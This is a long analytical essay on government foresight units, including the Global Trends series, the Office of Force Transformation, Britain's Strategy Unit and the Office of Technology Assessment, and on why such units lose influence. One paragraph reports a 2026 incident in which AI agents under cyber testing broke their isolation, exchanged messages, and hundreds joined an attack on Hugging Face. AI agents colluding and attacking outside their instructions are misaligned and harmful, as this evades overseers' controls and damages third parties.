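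The caption was honest, but it gave a policymaker nothing to act on. Unlike the British staff, who had rated "genuine intelligence" possible before 2035, *Global Trends 2040* gave no probability for AGI. It also did not list signs that AGI was getting closer or consider how its arrival would affect the rest of the report. The projections for the labour force and economic growth in 2040 would all need revision if machines could do most office work. None of the five scenarios, as summarised in the National Intelligence Council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040*, depends on AGI. In one, rapid technological advances help the democracies to flourish, and in another the United States and China compete for technological dominance while trading with each other.

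Global Trends 2040 also lists "runaway AI" with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war in a paragraph on threats that could damage life on a global scale. It describes such events as improbable, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, but says that identifying the risks in advance could still help. Even a brief mention of AI escaping human control was notable in an official intelligence publication in 2021. The report does not explain what "runaway AI" means or how it might happen.

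### The 2040 expectations in 2026

Many of the effects the council expected by 2040 had begun by 2026. Employers were using AI widely, and it had started to affect hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This fits the council's prediction of disruption, though the economy has not so far lost whole occupations.

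The chart's division between narrow and general systems fits later models poorly. By 2026 a single model could write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation. That was clearly more than one specific task, but people still disputed whether the model was AGI. The change had started before the council published. In mid-2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks without special training.

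The council also underestimated how quickly AI could change, although it wrote that technology timelines in general were shrinking. The ARC Prize Foundation tests AI on unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The best score on the test setup it uses to compare companies rose from about 0.5 per cent in the spring of 2026 to 62.7 per cent in September (*ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, both 2026). The foundation did not claim that the top-scoring model was AGI.

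Loss of control also became a practical problem sooner than the 2021 edition would have led readers to expect. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined a July incident in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was far from a threat to life on a global scale, but officials had to deal with AI systems acting outside their instructions 14 years before 2040. The council had mentioned that possibility only in a list of improbable disasters.

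### The record of the early editions

Few people have checked the series systematically. In *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (Political Science Quarterly, 2022), James Wirtz and Roger George reviewed the forecasts in the 2008 edition and identified several analytical biases that had shaped them. They also observed that intelligence scholars and practitioners had spent relatively little time studying why some long-range forecasts succeed and others fail.

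The first two editions have passed their target dates, so anyone can now compare some of their judgments with events.

| Edition | Judgment | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | World population of over 7 billion by 2010 | About 7 billion |
| 1997 | Saddam Hussein gone from power in Iraq by 2010 | Right, after an American invasion |
| 1997 | North Korea transformed within 15 years, ending military tension on the peninsula | Wrong |
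| 2000 | World oil demand above 100 million barrels a day in 2015 | About 95 million |
| 2000 | Adversaries would avoid American strengths and threaten the US homeland by other means | Al-Qaeda attacked nine months later |
| 2000 | Beijing's ability to control information probably "sharply reduced" by 2015 | Wrong |

These six examples don't measure the council's overall accuracy, but they fit what it said about its own method. In 2000 it had fairly high confidence in population trends and called its judgments on technology and government more speculative. The last row matters most for AI. In 2000 the council expected information technology to weaken the Chinese government's control, and 21 years later it expected AI and data to give authoritarian governments unprecedented powers of surveillance. Both times it foresaw that the technology would spread, but in 2000 it misjudged who would benefit,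 which is often the harder question and the more important one for security policy.

The series also had bad luck with financial crises, or perhaps a weakness in forecasting them. When the council reissued the 1997 edition that November, it said that the year's economic trends had supported its judgments, including that East Asia would keep growing. The Asian financial crisis had begun in July, and the council acknowledged the miss in 2000. The 2008 edition came out during an even larger crisis. RAND pointed out that this edition predicted continued rapid growth in the world economy, which had seemed reasonable in the middle of that year.

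### Whether anybody used the reports

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best test of the series' influence. In the 2017 edition, the council warned of a global pandemic and the economic disruption it could cause, according to ASIS International's *Intelligence Council Predicts Future Tensions Exacerbated by Climate Change, Technology, and Distrust*. Three years later, the United States was still badly prepared. The council conceded in 2021 that it had lacked a full picture of how disruptive a pandemic could be, but an administration that took the warning seriously would have had time to buy masks and rehearse a response. The Japan Times (2021) concluded that such insight is wasted when policymakers aren't paying attention.

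The council's refusal to recommend policies may have made the reports easier to ignore. RAND's researchers drew out the 2008 edition's implications for American policy, concentrating on issues where thinking about 2025 would lead a government to choose differently. A finding that AI will become more important passes this useful test only if somebody can name a decision, such as a weapons purchase or a rule for AI companies, that should change as a result.

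There is some evidence that the council's long-range work led to more analysis. After a classified 2008 assessment of climate change and national security, the council commissioned research on six countries and regions, held workshops with outside experts, and had its Long-Range Analysis Unit summarise the results for policymakers. But that assessment was separate from *Global Trends*, and the further research does not show that any decision changed. No publicly documented decision appears to rest on a *Global Trends* report.

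Supporters could reply that this is the wrong test. In 2000 the council wrote that the debate over the first edition had "matured our thinking overall", which it called the essential purpose of the exercise. It said that audiences at briefings and conferences had challenged the 1997 judgments, and that it had changed some of them. An analyst who has spent a year discussing technology with outsiders may write better secret papers for years afterwards, and nobody would trace the improvement to *Global Trends*. The argument is plausible but almost impossible to test, and it would also justify a smaller, cheaper exercise with no public report.

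### The closing of the Strategic Futures Group

By the summer of 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, was already in conflict with the council over an assessment of Venezuela. President Trump had claimed that the Venezuelan government controlled the gang Tren de Aragua, and used the claim to invoke the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime deportation law. The council concluded that the government did not control the gang. In April Gabbard's chief of staff, Joe Kent, asked for "some rewriting" so that nobody could use the document against her or the president, according to a New York Times report cited by Axios.

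Gabbard then dismissed two senior intelligence officials. Her office later said she had removed the council's former leaders for leaking classified information to reporters. In a statement quoted by PBS, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said he had seen no details to explain the dismissals, and that without evidence, staff would conclude their jobs depended on agreeing with the president.

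On 20 August 2025 Gabbard announced ODNI 2.0, a reorganisation of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The press release, ODNI (2025), promised to shrink the office by more than 40 per cent, while ODNI's *Fact Sheet* gave the figure as nearly 50 per cent. The *Fact Sheet* also announced that ODNI would eliminate the Strategic Futures Group. It accused the group of neglecting its original purpose, and claimed that members of the "deep state" had used it to push a partisan agenda.

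The office gave one piece of evidence, the draft of the 2025 *Global Trends* report. Gabbard's team had reviewed the draft and found that it violated professional standards of analysis to promote a political agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

These are two different accusations. A draft can contradict a president's priorities and still be sound, and the intelligence agencies' own standards require analysis to be independent of political considerations. Weak evidence or hidden uncertainty would be a proper reason to send the draft back, but the fact sheet does not quote the draft or name the standard it allegedly broke. Outsiders can't check that accusation without seeing the draft or Gabbard's review of it.

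Saving money was probably a minor motive. The fact sheet estimates annual savings of $7 million to $40 million for each of four other units that Gabbard was closing or shrinking, but gives no figure for the Strategic Futures Group. Cutting the group fits a wider shift away from long-range work. In the same document, Gabbard told the intelligence agencies' research arm to invest in near-term problems instead of "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant". She also gave the council some of the work of centres that dealt with cyber threats, weapons proliferation and foreign influence, so it took on more current business while losing its long-range staff.

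### The replies

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the reports had ever pursued a political agenda. He called it offensive for the director to question the professionalism of the people who wrote them. Straight Arrow News, which relayed his remarks from the New York Times, also reported that former officials suspected the motive was that the findings on climate change had become awkward for an administration that supported fossil fuels.

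Paul Pillar, a former national intelligence officer, defended Global Trends in more detail in his National Interest article *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*. He argued that Global Trends was more detached from current policy debates than almost anything else the intelligence agencies produced, because it looked so far ahead and identified problems rather than proposing solutions.

Pillar underestimates how political a choice of problems can be. In one of the 2021 scenarios, the European Union and China lead a global effort against climate change after a food catastrophe. An official who doubted the danger of climate change could fairly think that scenario wasn't neutral. But in another, the United States leads a revival of democracy, helped by partnerships between government and business. The published edition included futures to suit and to displease different readers. Gabbard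 could have asked the group to add one that took her doubts seriously, or published the draft with a dissent. She could also have let the council release it under its own name, since the reports had never claimed to speak for the administration.

InsideOver's *Così l'intelligence americana sceglie di non leggere più il mondo*, an Italian commentary, claims without evidence that Trump had already obstructed the 2021 edition during his first term. That edition was finished two months after he left office, which fits the claim, but the pandemic could also have delayed it.

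### After the closure

The series does not appear to have resumed. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) still publishes other work, and its *Reports & Publications 2026* (2026) includes statistics on surveillance powers and documents about Trump's first impeachment. The nearest substitute is ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which the law requires. It has sections on AI and quantum computing, but it concentrates on the most direct and serious threats over roughly the next year, so analysts writing it have little reason to ask what AI could do to the balance of power by 2045.

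To revive *Global Trends*, a future administration would have to assemble a new team and a large amount of data, according to Straight Arrow News. The council needed about 15 months for the 2000 edition. At that pace, a new team would have to start by October 2027, under the administration that closed the old one, to have a report ready when the next president takes office in January 2029.

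## Why foresight units lose influence

Supporters of foresight units usually blame their decline on impatient politicians, while critics blame the quality of the units' work. Researchers and former officials have offered several other explanations, and more than one may be true of the same unit. But each explanation implies when a unit would lose influence and who would turn against it, so it can be checked against what happened.

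### Short tenures

A defense secretary who supports long-range analysis commits money, staff and attention to it now, but the benefit comes under a successor, who gets the credit. If this is the main reason foresight units lose influence, we would expect the longest-serving secretaries to use such analysis most, and to lose interest in it as their terms run out.

The Department of Defense Historical Office gives dates for every secretary. Leaving out acting secretaries and Hegseth's unfinished term, 18 terms began and ended between January 1973 and January 2025, including two for Rumsfeld. The shortest was Elliot Richardson's, at 114 days, and the longest was Caspar Weinberger's, at 2,497 days, or 6.8 years. The median lies halfway between the ninth and tenth terms in order of length, which were Hagel's 720 days and Schlesinger's 870:

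(720 + 870) ÷ 2 = 795 days, or about 2.2 years.

A 20-year horizon is nine times as long as a typical defense secretary's term. A few long terms raise the mean to 2.8 years, so the Pentagon has about seven secretaries in 20 years. A secretary who received a study on a randomly chosen day had, on average, just under two years left in the job.

Length of tenure doesn't explain why some secretaries of defense used the Office of Net Assessment and others did not. Harold Brown and William Cohen served almost equally long, 1,460 and 1,457 days, but Andrew Marshall, the office's director, was influential under Brown, while Cohen tried to move him out of the Pentagon. Caspar Weinberger had the longest term of any secretary Marshall served under and made little use of him.

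Short tenures are also a poor explanation of why a particular unit loses influence in a particular year, because the leaders in these cases acted early, when they had the most time ahead of them. Cohen announced his plan about ten months after taking office, and Hagel took nine months to put the office under the policy staff. Hegseth closed it after 47 days. Gabbard had been director of national intelligence for about six months when she scrapped the *Global Trends* team. Short tenures probably do keep demand for long-range work low in general.

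A leader can also lose interest without leaving. Civil Service World's *From missions to milestones* describes how one British government replaced its long-term "missions" with six milestones, and then with three priorities. The government also moved the unit responsible for the missions into the prime minister's office.

### Patrons and their successors

Cohen, Hagel, Hegseth and Gabbard had all inherited the unit they cut or moved. A patron's successor brings their own advisers and is unfamiliar with the unit they are funding. If influence depends on patronage, it should fall soon after the patron leaves, however good the work is, and recover if another admirer takes office, as Marshall's did when Rumsfeld replaced Cohen.

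Some evidence from other countries supports this. *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (School of International Futures, 2021) draws on a literature review, interviews about eight countries and a workshop with practitioners. It concludes that visible champions had sometimes been critical, because they gave foresight work "support, drive and cover" where there was little demand for it. The school sells foresight services, so its admission that demand can be weak is more credible than its praise for the work.

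However, the explanation is easy to overuse. New leaders reorganise many things in their first year, and some units disappear simply because they are on a list of possible savings.

### Advice without authority

A foresight unit can produce findings, but only officials with budgets can act on them, and those officials usually have other priorities. After several findings go unused, officials learn that they can safely ignore the unit, and ambitious people avoid working there. If this explanation is right, a unit with its own budget, or a say over other people's plans, should keep its influence longer.

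The most detailed evidence comes from Germany, where Priebe, Veit and Warnke interviewed 31 civil servants in 2021 and 2022 for *Understanding Foresight-Policy Interactions*. The interviewees included working-level staff and managers, with at least one person from every federal ministry. Most had commissioned foresight studies or worked in a foresight group. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, and the team then tested its preliminary findings on a group of 16 officials from all the ministries and on foresight practitioners.

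The German government had 35 officials working mainly on foresight and a total foresight budget of more than €10 million a year. But no rule required anyone to use the results, and nobody faced consequences for ignoring them. One official compared ministries to allotments whose tenants resent anyone else digging there. Foresight work spans several ministries' responsibilities but has no policy area of its own.

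Foresight units lose influence partly because of how ministries work together. One ministry drafts a policy alone, and the others then check the draft for damage to their own interests, a habit that political scientists call *negative coordination*. In such a system, no ministry is clearly responsible for a study of how an ageing population will affect the army, schools and tax revenue. Ministries may still quote the study, but Priebe and colleagues argue that ministries in a negotiation will pick out the parts that support their existing positions.

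The study's findings are limited because the interviewees had worked on foresight themselves. They know the obstacles well, but they are less likely to tell a researcher that ministers ignored their papers because the papers were poor. The researchers also did not try to measure effects on policy decisions.

Much of the other research has a similar design. *"Mainstreaming" foresight program development in the public sector* (Janzwood and Piereder, 2019) combines a literature review with three rounds of interviews during an 18-month project with a young foresight programme. The OECD's *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice* (2022) uses case studies and interviews with experts from established foresight institutions. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (2024) conducted interviews in 12 countries for the Swiss foreign ministry.

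The UN governance office UNPOG came to much the same view as the German researchers. Its *Institutionalizing Foresight* (2026) describes most of the world's foresight units as isolated from the main decisions of government. But isolation could be why a unit has no influence, or it could have come about because officials read the unit's work and found it useless.

### The Office of Force Transformation

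Rumsfeld set up the Office of Force Transformation in late 2001 to push the Pentagon towards new ways of fighting. Its director, Arthur Cebrowski, was a retired vice admiral known for *network-centric warfare*, the idea that forces linked by computer networks can share what they see and act faster than an enemy. According to Defense Industry Daily's *OFT Faces Different Future Without Cebrowski*, he had 11 officers, seven civilians and $20 million a year, and his job was to offer alternative views of the armed forces 20 years ahead.

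Cebrowski's staff, unlike Marshall's, also built and tested equipment. They developed the Stiletto, an experimental high-speed boat for special forces, and a vehicle-mounted "pain ray" meant to drive people away without killing them. They produced a fleet study that recommended a larger number of smaller, cheaper ships.

The Government Accountability Office's *Military Transformation* (2004) examined the arrangements. The Pentagon expected to spend about $263 billion on transformation over six years. Each service wrote an annual plan for its share, and Cebrowski's staff reviewed the plans but could not change them. Cebrowski told Congress that he encouraged transformation but did not "direct" it. Nearly three years after the office opened, the Pentagon had still not approved its charter.

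Pentagon officials replied that Cebrowski could persuade people, and that the power to give orders would only speed some things up. They had at least one example of his influence. In April 2004 his staff briefed Rumsfeld on their first review, and officials said they had put some of its findings into that year's defense guidance. The guidance told the Pentagon's research director to draw up a plan for directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, up to 2020. Few foresight units can point to an instruction like that, although it called only for a plan.

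The Heritage Foundation's *A Congressional Guide to Defense Transformation* overstates the weakness of Cebrowski's office. It says the auditors found that the office had no charter or formal responsibilities, but they wrote that about an informal committee on transformation and listed several formal duties for the office. Heritage makes a better point about the services, which could largely define transformation as they wished. An admiral or general could therefore call his existing programme "transformational" and had no need to fight the office.

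The auditors also warned that progress would be hard to sustain when key people left. Cebrowski, who had cancer, retired a few weeks later and died in November 2005. The Pentagon never appointed a permanent successor, and Air & Space Forces Magazine called the office "rudderless". In August 2006 Eric Edelman, the Pentagon's policy chief, announced that the office would close. According to Nextgov's *DOD decides to close Office of Force Transformation* (2006), the closure was part of the most significant reorganisation of the policy office since 1993. The analysts were to join the policy staff, and the technical projects were to move to the department's research and acquisition side.

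People who had followed the office disagreed about why it closed. In Nextgov's *DOD's Office of Force Transformation to close* (2006), Philip Coyle of the Center for Defense Information said it had depended on Cebrowski's energy and lacked "real money". In *Pentagon Closing Transformation Shop* (2006), the defense analyst Bob Work saw the closure as a sign of how hard it was to transform the armed forces during a long war. An insider told that article's writer that senior officials' lack of interest in replacing Cebrowski had hobbled the office, so dividing it up made sense.

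Others called the closure a success. Terry Pudas, the acting director, said in Route Fifty's *DOD ends think-tank effort* (2006) that his staff had done what was expected of them as a catalyst. Thomas Barnett, a military theorist and an ally of Cebrowski, argued in a passage quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Office of Force Transformation* that Cebrowski's ideas had become mainstream, so the office was always going to have a short life. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Transformation* notes that the concept had become less prominent in defense policy than in President Bush's first years. That could mean either that the idea had been widely accepted or that people had lost interest in it.

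The case complicates the patronage explanation. Rumsfeld, the office's patron, was still secretary when it lost its director and when it closed, and he stayed until December. The office closed despite having devices to show visitors and a traceable effect on official guidance.

### The Prime Minister's Strategy Unit

A foresight unit that keeps its distance from a leader can reach conclusions he doesn't want to hear, but its staff may not know what he has to decide next week, and he may stop inviting them to meetings. If they help with that decision, he will ask for more help of that kind, until they do their long-range work in whatever time is left. If this explanation is right, distant units should lose influence because leaders ignore them, and close ones should either neglect long-range work or lose influence when their leader does.

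Britain had this problem before it had a strategy unit. Jill Rutter, who worked in the prime minister's Policy Unit in the mid-1990s, describes that period in the Institute for Government's *Strategy Unit RIP*. The unit's eight people covered all of domestic policy and spent their time on daily emergencies. The Cabinet Office was supposed to bring departments together, but officials came to one meeting on lone parents with instructions not to give up any of their departments' territory.

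When Tony Blair took office in 1997, nobody offered him people to work on his priorities, and he created his own units, according to the New Statesman. The Strategy Unit, formed in 2002, combined the Forward Strategy Unit in Downing Street with the Performance and Innovation Unit, whose job was to challenge conventional policy. Blair recalled staffing his new units largely with outsiders (History of Government, *Filling the hole in the centre*, 2024). Geoff Mulgan, who led the Strategy Unit, also ran the Policy Unit for a time, so he was responsible for both long-term strategy and the daily agenda.

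A parliamentary committee concluded after an inquiry in 2006 that the Strategy Unit had added valuable capacity, but that departments needed to be more involved in its work. Rutter, by then strategy director at the environment department, praised the unit in her evidence, although she thought the committee expected her to complain that it interfered in departments' work.

It survived Blair's resignation in 2007, but his party lost the 2010 election and David Cameron's coalition government disbanded it about six months later. The Institute for Government (2015) argues that Cameron deliberately weakened the centre of government, because he had promised to employ fewer special advisers and had a coalition to hold together. Rutter accepted that the closure might make sense in the short term, because the new ministers knew what they wanted and needed staff to carry it out, not a unit that might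 develop a competing agenda. She expected them to miss the unit later, when they ran out of ideas.

To some extent they did. Cameron gradually strengthened the centre again, and a 2013 review by Sir Jon Day, chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, led to a small horizon-scanning team under the cabinet secretary. The Future Governance Forum's *Into Power 02* (2024) lists the Strategy Unit's abolition among the changes of 2010 that turned out less well. Still, Cameron did not recreate the unit, and a small replacement would also make sense if he needed only part of its work. Global Dashboard's *Cameron to abolish Prime Minister’s Strategy Unit* opposed the closure but acknowledged that many observers thought the unit had declined since Mulgan's time.

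### Threatened programmes and partisan suspicion

When a finding threatens a weapons programme, the programme's owners may fight back, and the leader who commissioned the work then has to decide whether it is worth the trouble. If this is how units lose influence, the attacks should come from the owners of threatened programmes and be worst when the unit is most influential. The services' reaction to Marshall in 2001 fits both predictions.

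Most of the other episodes do not show a foresight unit losing influence because its conclusions made enemies. Cohen and Hagel wanted a smaller headquarters, and Senator Grassley objected to the Office of Net Assessment's contracts. Cebrowski's call for smaller ships could have made enemies in the Navy, but none of the accounts of his office's closure blames them.

Partisan suspicion arises when a new government sees that a unit has written about a politically sensitive subject, or has hired someone the government's supporters dislike, and assumes that the staff are opponents. The leader can then please supporters by closing the unit. Closures with this cause should follow a change of party and come with public accusations. Both American closures in 2025 did, but the episodes of 1997, 2006 and 2013 did not.

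Fear of political trouble can also weaken a unit that survives. The German officials told Priebe and colleagues that people often mistake gloomy scenarios for predictions or even plans, so many of the officials' coworkers were reluctant to publish them. Showing a scenario to only a few officials makes a scandal unlikely, but the scenario is then unlikely to influence anyone else.

### Successes that nobody can show

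One explanation is that foresight units can't show what they achieved when the budget comes round, while their wrong forecasts are easy to quote. If a government prepares for a danger and the danger passes, the preparation has no visible result. An official who uses an idea from a foresight paper ten years later may not remember where it came from. If this explanation is right, units should do better when they keep good records of their effects or produce something visible between long studies.

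The School of International Futures looked for evidence that foresight had changed policy. It found policy-makers who said they valued the work, but had much more difficulty linking a piece of foresight to a particular decision. It cites Singapore as an encouraging example because the country has long practised foresight and recovered from the global financial crisis faster than other countries. This is weak evidence, since Singapore also differs from those countries in its size, savings, trade and government.

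Cebrowski's office had the same difficulty. GAO found that the Pentagon's few measures of its transformation efforts counted activities, such as giving a briefing or drafting a plan for experiments, and didn't show whether the efforts were working. The office's staff of 18 could hardly prove their contribution when the department couldn't identify which of its programmes were transformational.

### Five declines compared

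| Explanation | Net Assessment, 1997 | Force Transformation, 2006 | Strategy Unit, 2010 | Net Assessment, 2025 | *Global Trends* team, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders leave too soon | Poor fit, new secretary | Possible, Rumsfeld's sixth year | Poor fit, new government | Poor fit, 47 days in | Poor fit, about six months in |
| No money or authority | True, as in better years | True from the start | True from the start | True, as in better years | True from the start |
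| Lost its patron | Good fit | Lost its director, kept its patron | Good fit | Plausible | Plausible |
| Threatened programmes | Little sign | Possible, the fleet study | Little sign | Little sign | Partly, clashed with the president's priorities |
| Too distant or too close | Too distant from Cohen | Unclear | Close to the previous government | Unclear | Distant |
| Seen as partisan | No | No sign | Partly | Yes | Yes |
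| Successes hard to show | Yes, mostly secret | Yes, no measures | Partly, a committee praised it | Yes, mostly secret | Yes |
| Weak work | Unclear | Unclear | Some observers saw a decline | Disputed | Alleged, draft unpublished |

The loss of a patron or director is the explanation that fits best, though the evidence for it in 2025 is mostly that the leaders were new. A lack of authority can't explain the timing, because these units never had much. But it helps explain why leaders could close them so easily, since closing them didn't stop anyone else's work.

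All five cases are units that lost influence, so the table could make any common feature of small government offices look like a cause of decline. The Office of Net Assessment survived nearly seven years under Weinberger even though he took little interest in it and it had no authority over programmes and almost no public output.

Singapore is the usual example of lasting success. Choo and Fergnani's *The adoption and institutionalization of governmental foresight practices in Singapore* (2021) draws on documents and 11 interviews with senior figures. According to Priebe and colleagues, it stresses the role of individuals who championed foresight inside the government. The same party has also governed Singapore since 1959, so no incoming government has been able to close a foresight unit set up by a rival party.

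### When the work deserves to be ignored

Some units lose influence because their work is not good enough. A deputy secretary who spends two hours on a paper about 2045 has two hours less for other work. If the paper is vague, he learns nothing he can use, and after a few such papers he reasonably stops reading them. The unit then loses its access to him, and the next leader sees no reason to keep the unit.

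The vague statements about AI in *Global Strategic Trends* and *Global Trends 2040* would not help a reader choose between two budgets. Some foresight work may not be meant to help anyone choose. According to an assessment of a South Korean exercise quoted by Priebe and colleagues, foresight sometimes becomes a cliché or a way to put off urgent decisions. The OECD's *A framework for rethinking institutional set-ups for anticipatory innovation* warns that governments often copy one another's arrangements without adapting them. A unit that exists because other governments have one may never have had a reader who wanted its work. The Centre for Public Impact reports that some people dismiss the whole field as "hocus-pocus", which is too harsh on careful work but a natural reaction to papers that nothing could prove wrong.

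If a think tank, an intelligence agency and a university have all reached the same conclusion, a minister doesn't need a government foresight unit to reach it again. Closing a unit whose work is sound but redundant would be reasonable.

The main problem with blaming poor work for a unit's loss of influence is that neglect can also cause poor work. A unit without access doesn't know which decisions are coming and can't get good data, so its papers become vaguer and its best staff leave. An auditor arriving ten years later would see weak papers and no readers, and couldn't tell which came first. Marshall's career is some evidence that poor work wasn't the main cause in his case. He used much the same methods under Brown, Weinberger, Cohen and Rumsfeld, and the quality of his work is unlikely to have risen and fallen with each change of secretary. But a secretary's enthusiasm doesn't prove that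 the work was good.

The papers themselves would be better evidence. Independent judges could rate a sample from before and after the unit lost access to leaders, without knowing the dates or what happened later. If the early papers were specific and well argued, and quality fell only after the unit lost access, neglect is the better explanation. If the papers were already poor while leaders were still reading them, the leaders were probably right to stop. The judges should also compare each paper with what outsiders had published by then, to see whether the unit added anything.

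Notes that officials made at the time would also help show whether they rejected a paper or neglected it. Officials who wrote that its assumptions were wrong, and gave reasons, rejected it. Those who never opened it, or who agreed with it but did nothing because the costs fell in their own term, neglected it.

Warnings that came true are weaker evidence of neglect than they seem. The School of International Futures points out that many foresight exercises had identified pandemics as a danger before COVID-19 and that governments failed to act. But a fair count would include every danger that the same exercises featured just as prominently and that never arrived, because no government could have afforded to prepare for them all.

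For the Office of Net Assessment, most of these checks would require access to secret papers. The Strategy Unit would be easier to start with, because it published many of its reports and the governments that received them have left office.

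## Designs meant to protect foresight units

A design that protects a foresight unit has to make the unit hard for the next leader to close and give that leader a reason to read its work. Most proposals deal with closure, but a unit can be safe from closure even if nobody acts on its work.

A unit's founders can choose its legal basis, reporting line, funding source and the length of its head's term. They can also decide who reads its work, whether to make it public, and whether to require leaders to reply to its findings or tie those findings to the budget.

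### A legal basis: the weapons-testing office

The usual advice is to write the unit into law, so that a secretary can't close it with a memo. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, formally the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, already has that protection. It does no foresight, but it is a good test of the advice because it is small and independent, and the armed services often dislike its findings. Hegseth cut it back less than three months after he closed the Office of Net Assessment.

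Congress created the testing office in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The law is unusually detailed, and about as strong as a foresight unit could hope for. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, the president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, the director can see any Pentagon records he considers necessary, and he must report to Congress every year. He must also have "sufficient professional staff" for his duties. According to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*, no weapon can go into full production without the office's approval.

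On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop any function that the law did not require. He cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended all contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office cost about $377 million a year, and he expected to save more than $300 million of that. Even at $250,000 each, the 96 posts he cut would account for only $24 million of the saving, so most of it had to come from contracts and other spending.

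The cut was very deep by either of two counts, although fewer people left than there were posts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 posts were filled, while Military Times counted only 82 civilians at the time of the order.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026) gives figures for the office's posts and workload. The first column below uses the fiscal 2024 oversight list, and the other two use the fiscal 2025 list.

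| | Before the order | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Weapons programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 | 173 |
| Programmes per post | 2.1 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

The last row is a rough guide, because the posts include administrative staff. The list shrank partly for ordinary reasons, such as finished tests and cancelled programmes. But the staff who assess weapons told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. When the support contract stopped, they had trouble getting test data for about two months. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with unrecorded faults, though the auditors did not identify a case of this.

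Hegseth argued for accepting that risk in order to get weapons to troops faster, and later said that the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The auditors agreed that the changes had streamlined some processes. However, Congress had created the office to prevent a secretary from accepting more risk for the sake of speed on his own, and the law did not stop Hegseth from doing most of that.

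Hegseth told the office to drop whatever was not in the law. The reorganisation abolished its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, probably the part closest to long-range work. If a law required only that a foresight unit exist, nearly all of the unit's work could be cut in the same way. To protect that work, the law would have to list what the unit must produce and how often.

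The law did give Congress a reason to keep asking questions. A Senate committee called for GAO's review, and the defense act for fiscal 2026 required the secretary to request enough money for the director to do his job. The number of posts rose by half from its low point, though nobody has shown that pressure from Congress caused the increase. Congress also instructed the Pentagon to report on the effects of the cuts within 60 days after that year's spending act passed, but the office had not sent the report by May 2026.

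Legislators may add more rules. The House's defense bill for fiscal 2027 has a section on the testing office's deputy directors, according to Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation. The deputies had held a senior rank that made them roughly equal to two-star generals when they dealt with the armed services, but Hegseth's reorganisation removed it. The bill had not become law by July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

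### A law without money: the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give legislators early warning of the good and bad effects of new technology. It was much larger than any of the defense foresight units. AIP's *Technology Assessment* (2007) reports that it had about 200 employees and a budget of about $22 million at the end. In 23 years it produced roughly 750 assessments and other papers, on subjects from energy to health care. A board with members from both parties and both chambers oversaw it.

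In 1995, as a new Republican majority in Congress was cutting the size of government, Senator Ernest Hollings tried to save the Office of Technology Assessment. The Senate set aside his amendment by 54 votes to 45, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). The House had wanted to move the office's work to the Congressional Research Service with $15 million, but House and Senate negotiators agreed to end the office.

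Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the office's structure, duties and powers remain in force, though it has had no staff for three decades. Legislators could revive it by funding it and appointing a new board. The House tried in 2019 with $6 million, but the final spending act gave the office nothing. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* reports that negotiators instead added $40 million to the budget of the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

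GAO had been doing technology assessments since 2002, which weakened the case for reviving the old office. When Congress paid for a study of its need for scientific advice, the reviewers did not evaluate a revival, because GAO was already building up the same capability. GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, about one a year. The old office's total of 750 includes many shorter papers, so the two totals aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that Congress accepted much less of this work after the office closed.

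Critics wanted the office closed partly because its reports could arrive too late for the votes they were meant to inform. Some legislators also thought it duplicated work done elsewhere or served only a small group of members. The office had also made enemies over missile defense. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation accused it of leaking sensitive information about President Reagan's programme, and a Republican congressman was still citing that accusation at a hearing in 2019.

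Hegseth could not abolish the testing office because only Congress could repeal the law that established it. Congress closed the technology office in 1995 without repealing its law. A law therefore protects a unit better against a hostile secretary than against a hostile legislature, but either can still leave the unit without a working staff.

### Reporting line, budget and term

A direct reporting line stops officials below the secretary from softening or delaying an unwelcome finding. In 1993 Congress deleted a sentence under which the testing director reported to the secretary personally, without anyone's review. A year later it gave him the right to take his views to the secretary and deputy secretary without approval. The U.S. Code (2018) listed him among the officials who report directly to the secretary.

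None of this helped in 2025, because the secretary made the cuts. Reporting directly to a leader protects a unit from everyone except that leader. The unit may also lose contact with the officials who draft budgets and strategies, which was Hagel's reason for moving the Office of Net Assessment under the policy staff.

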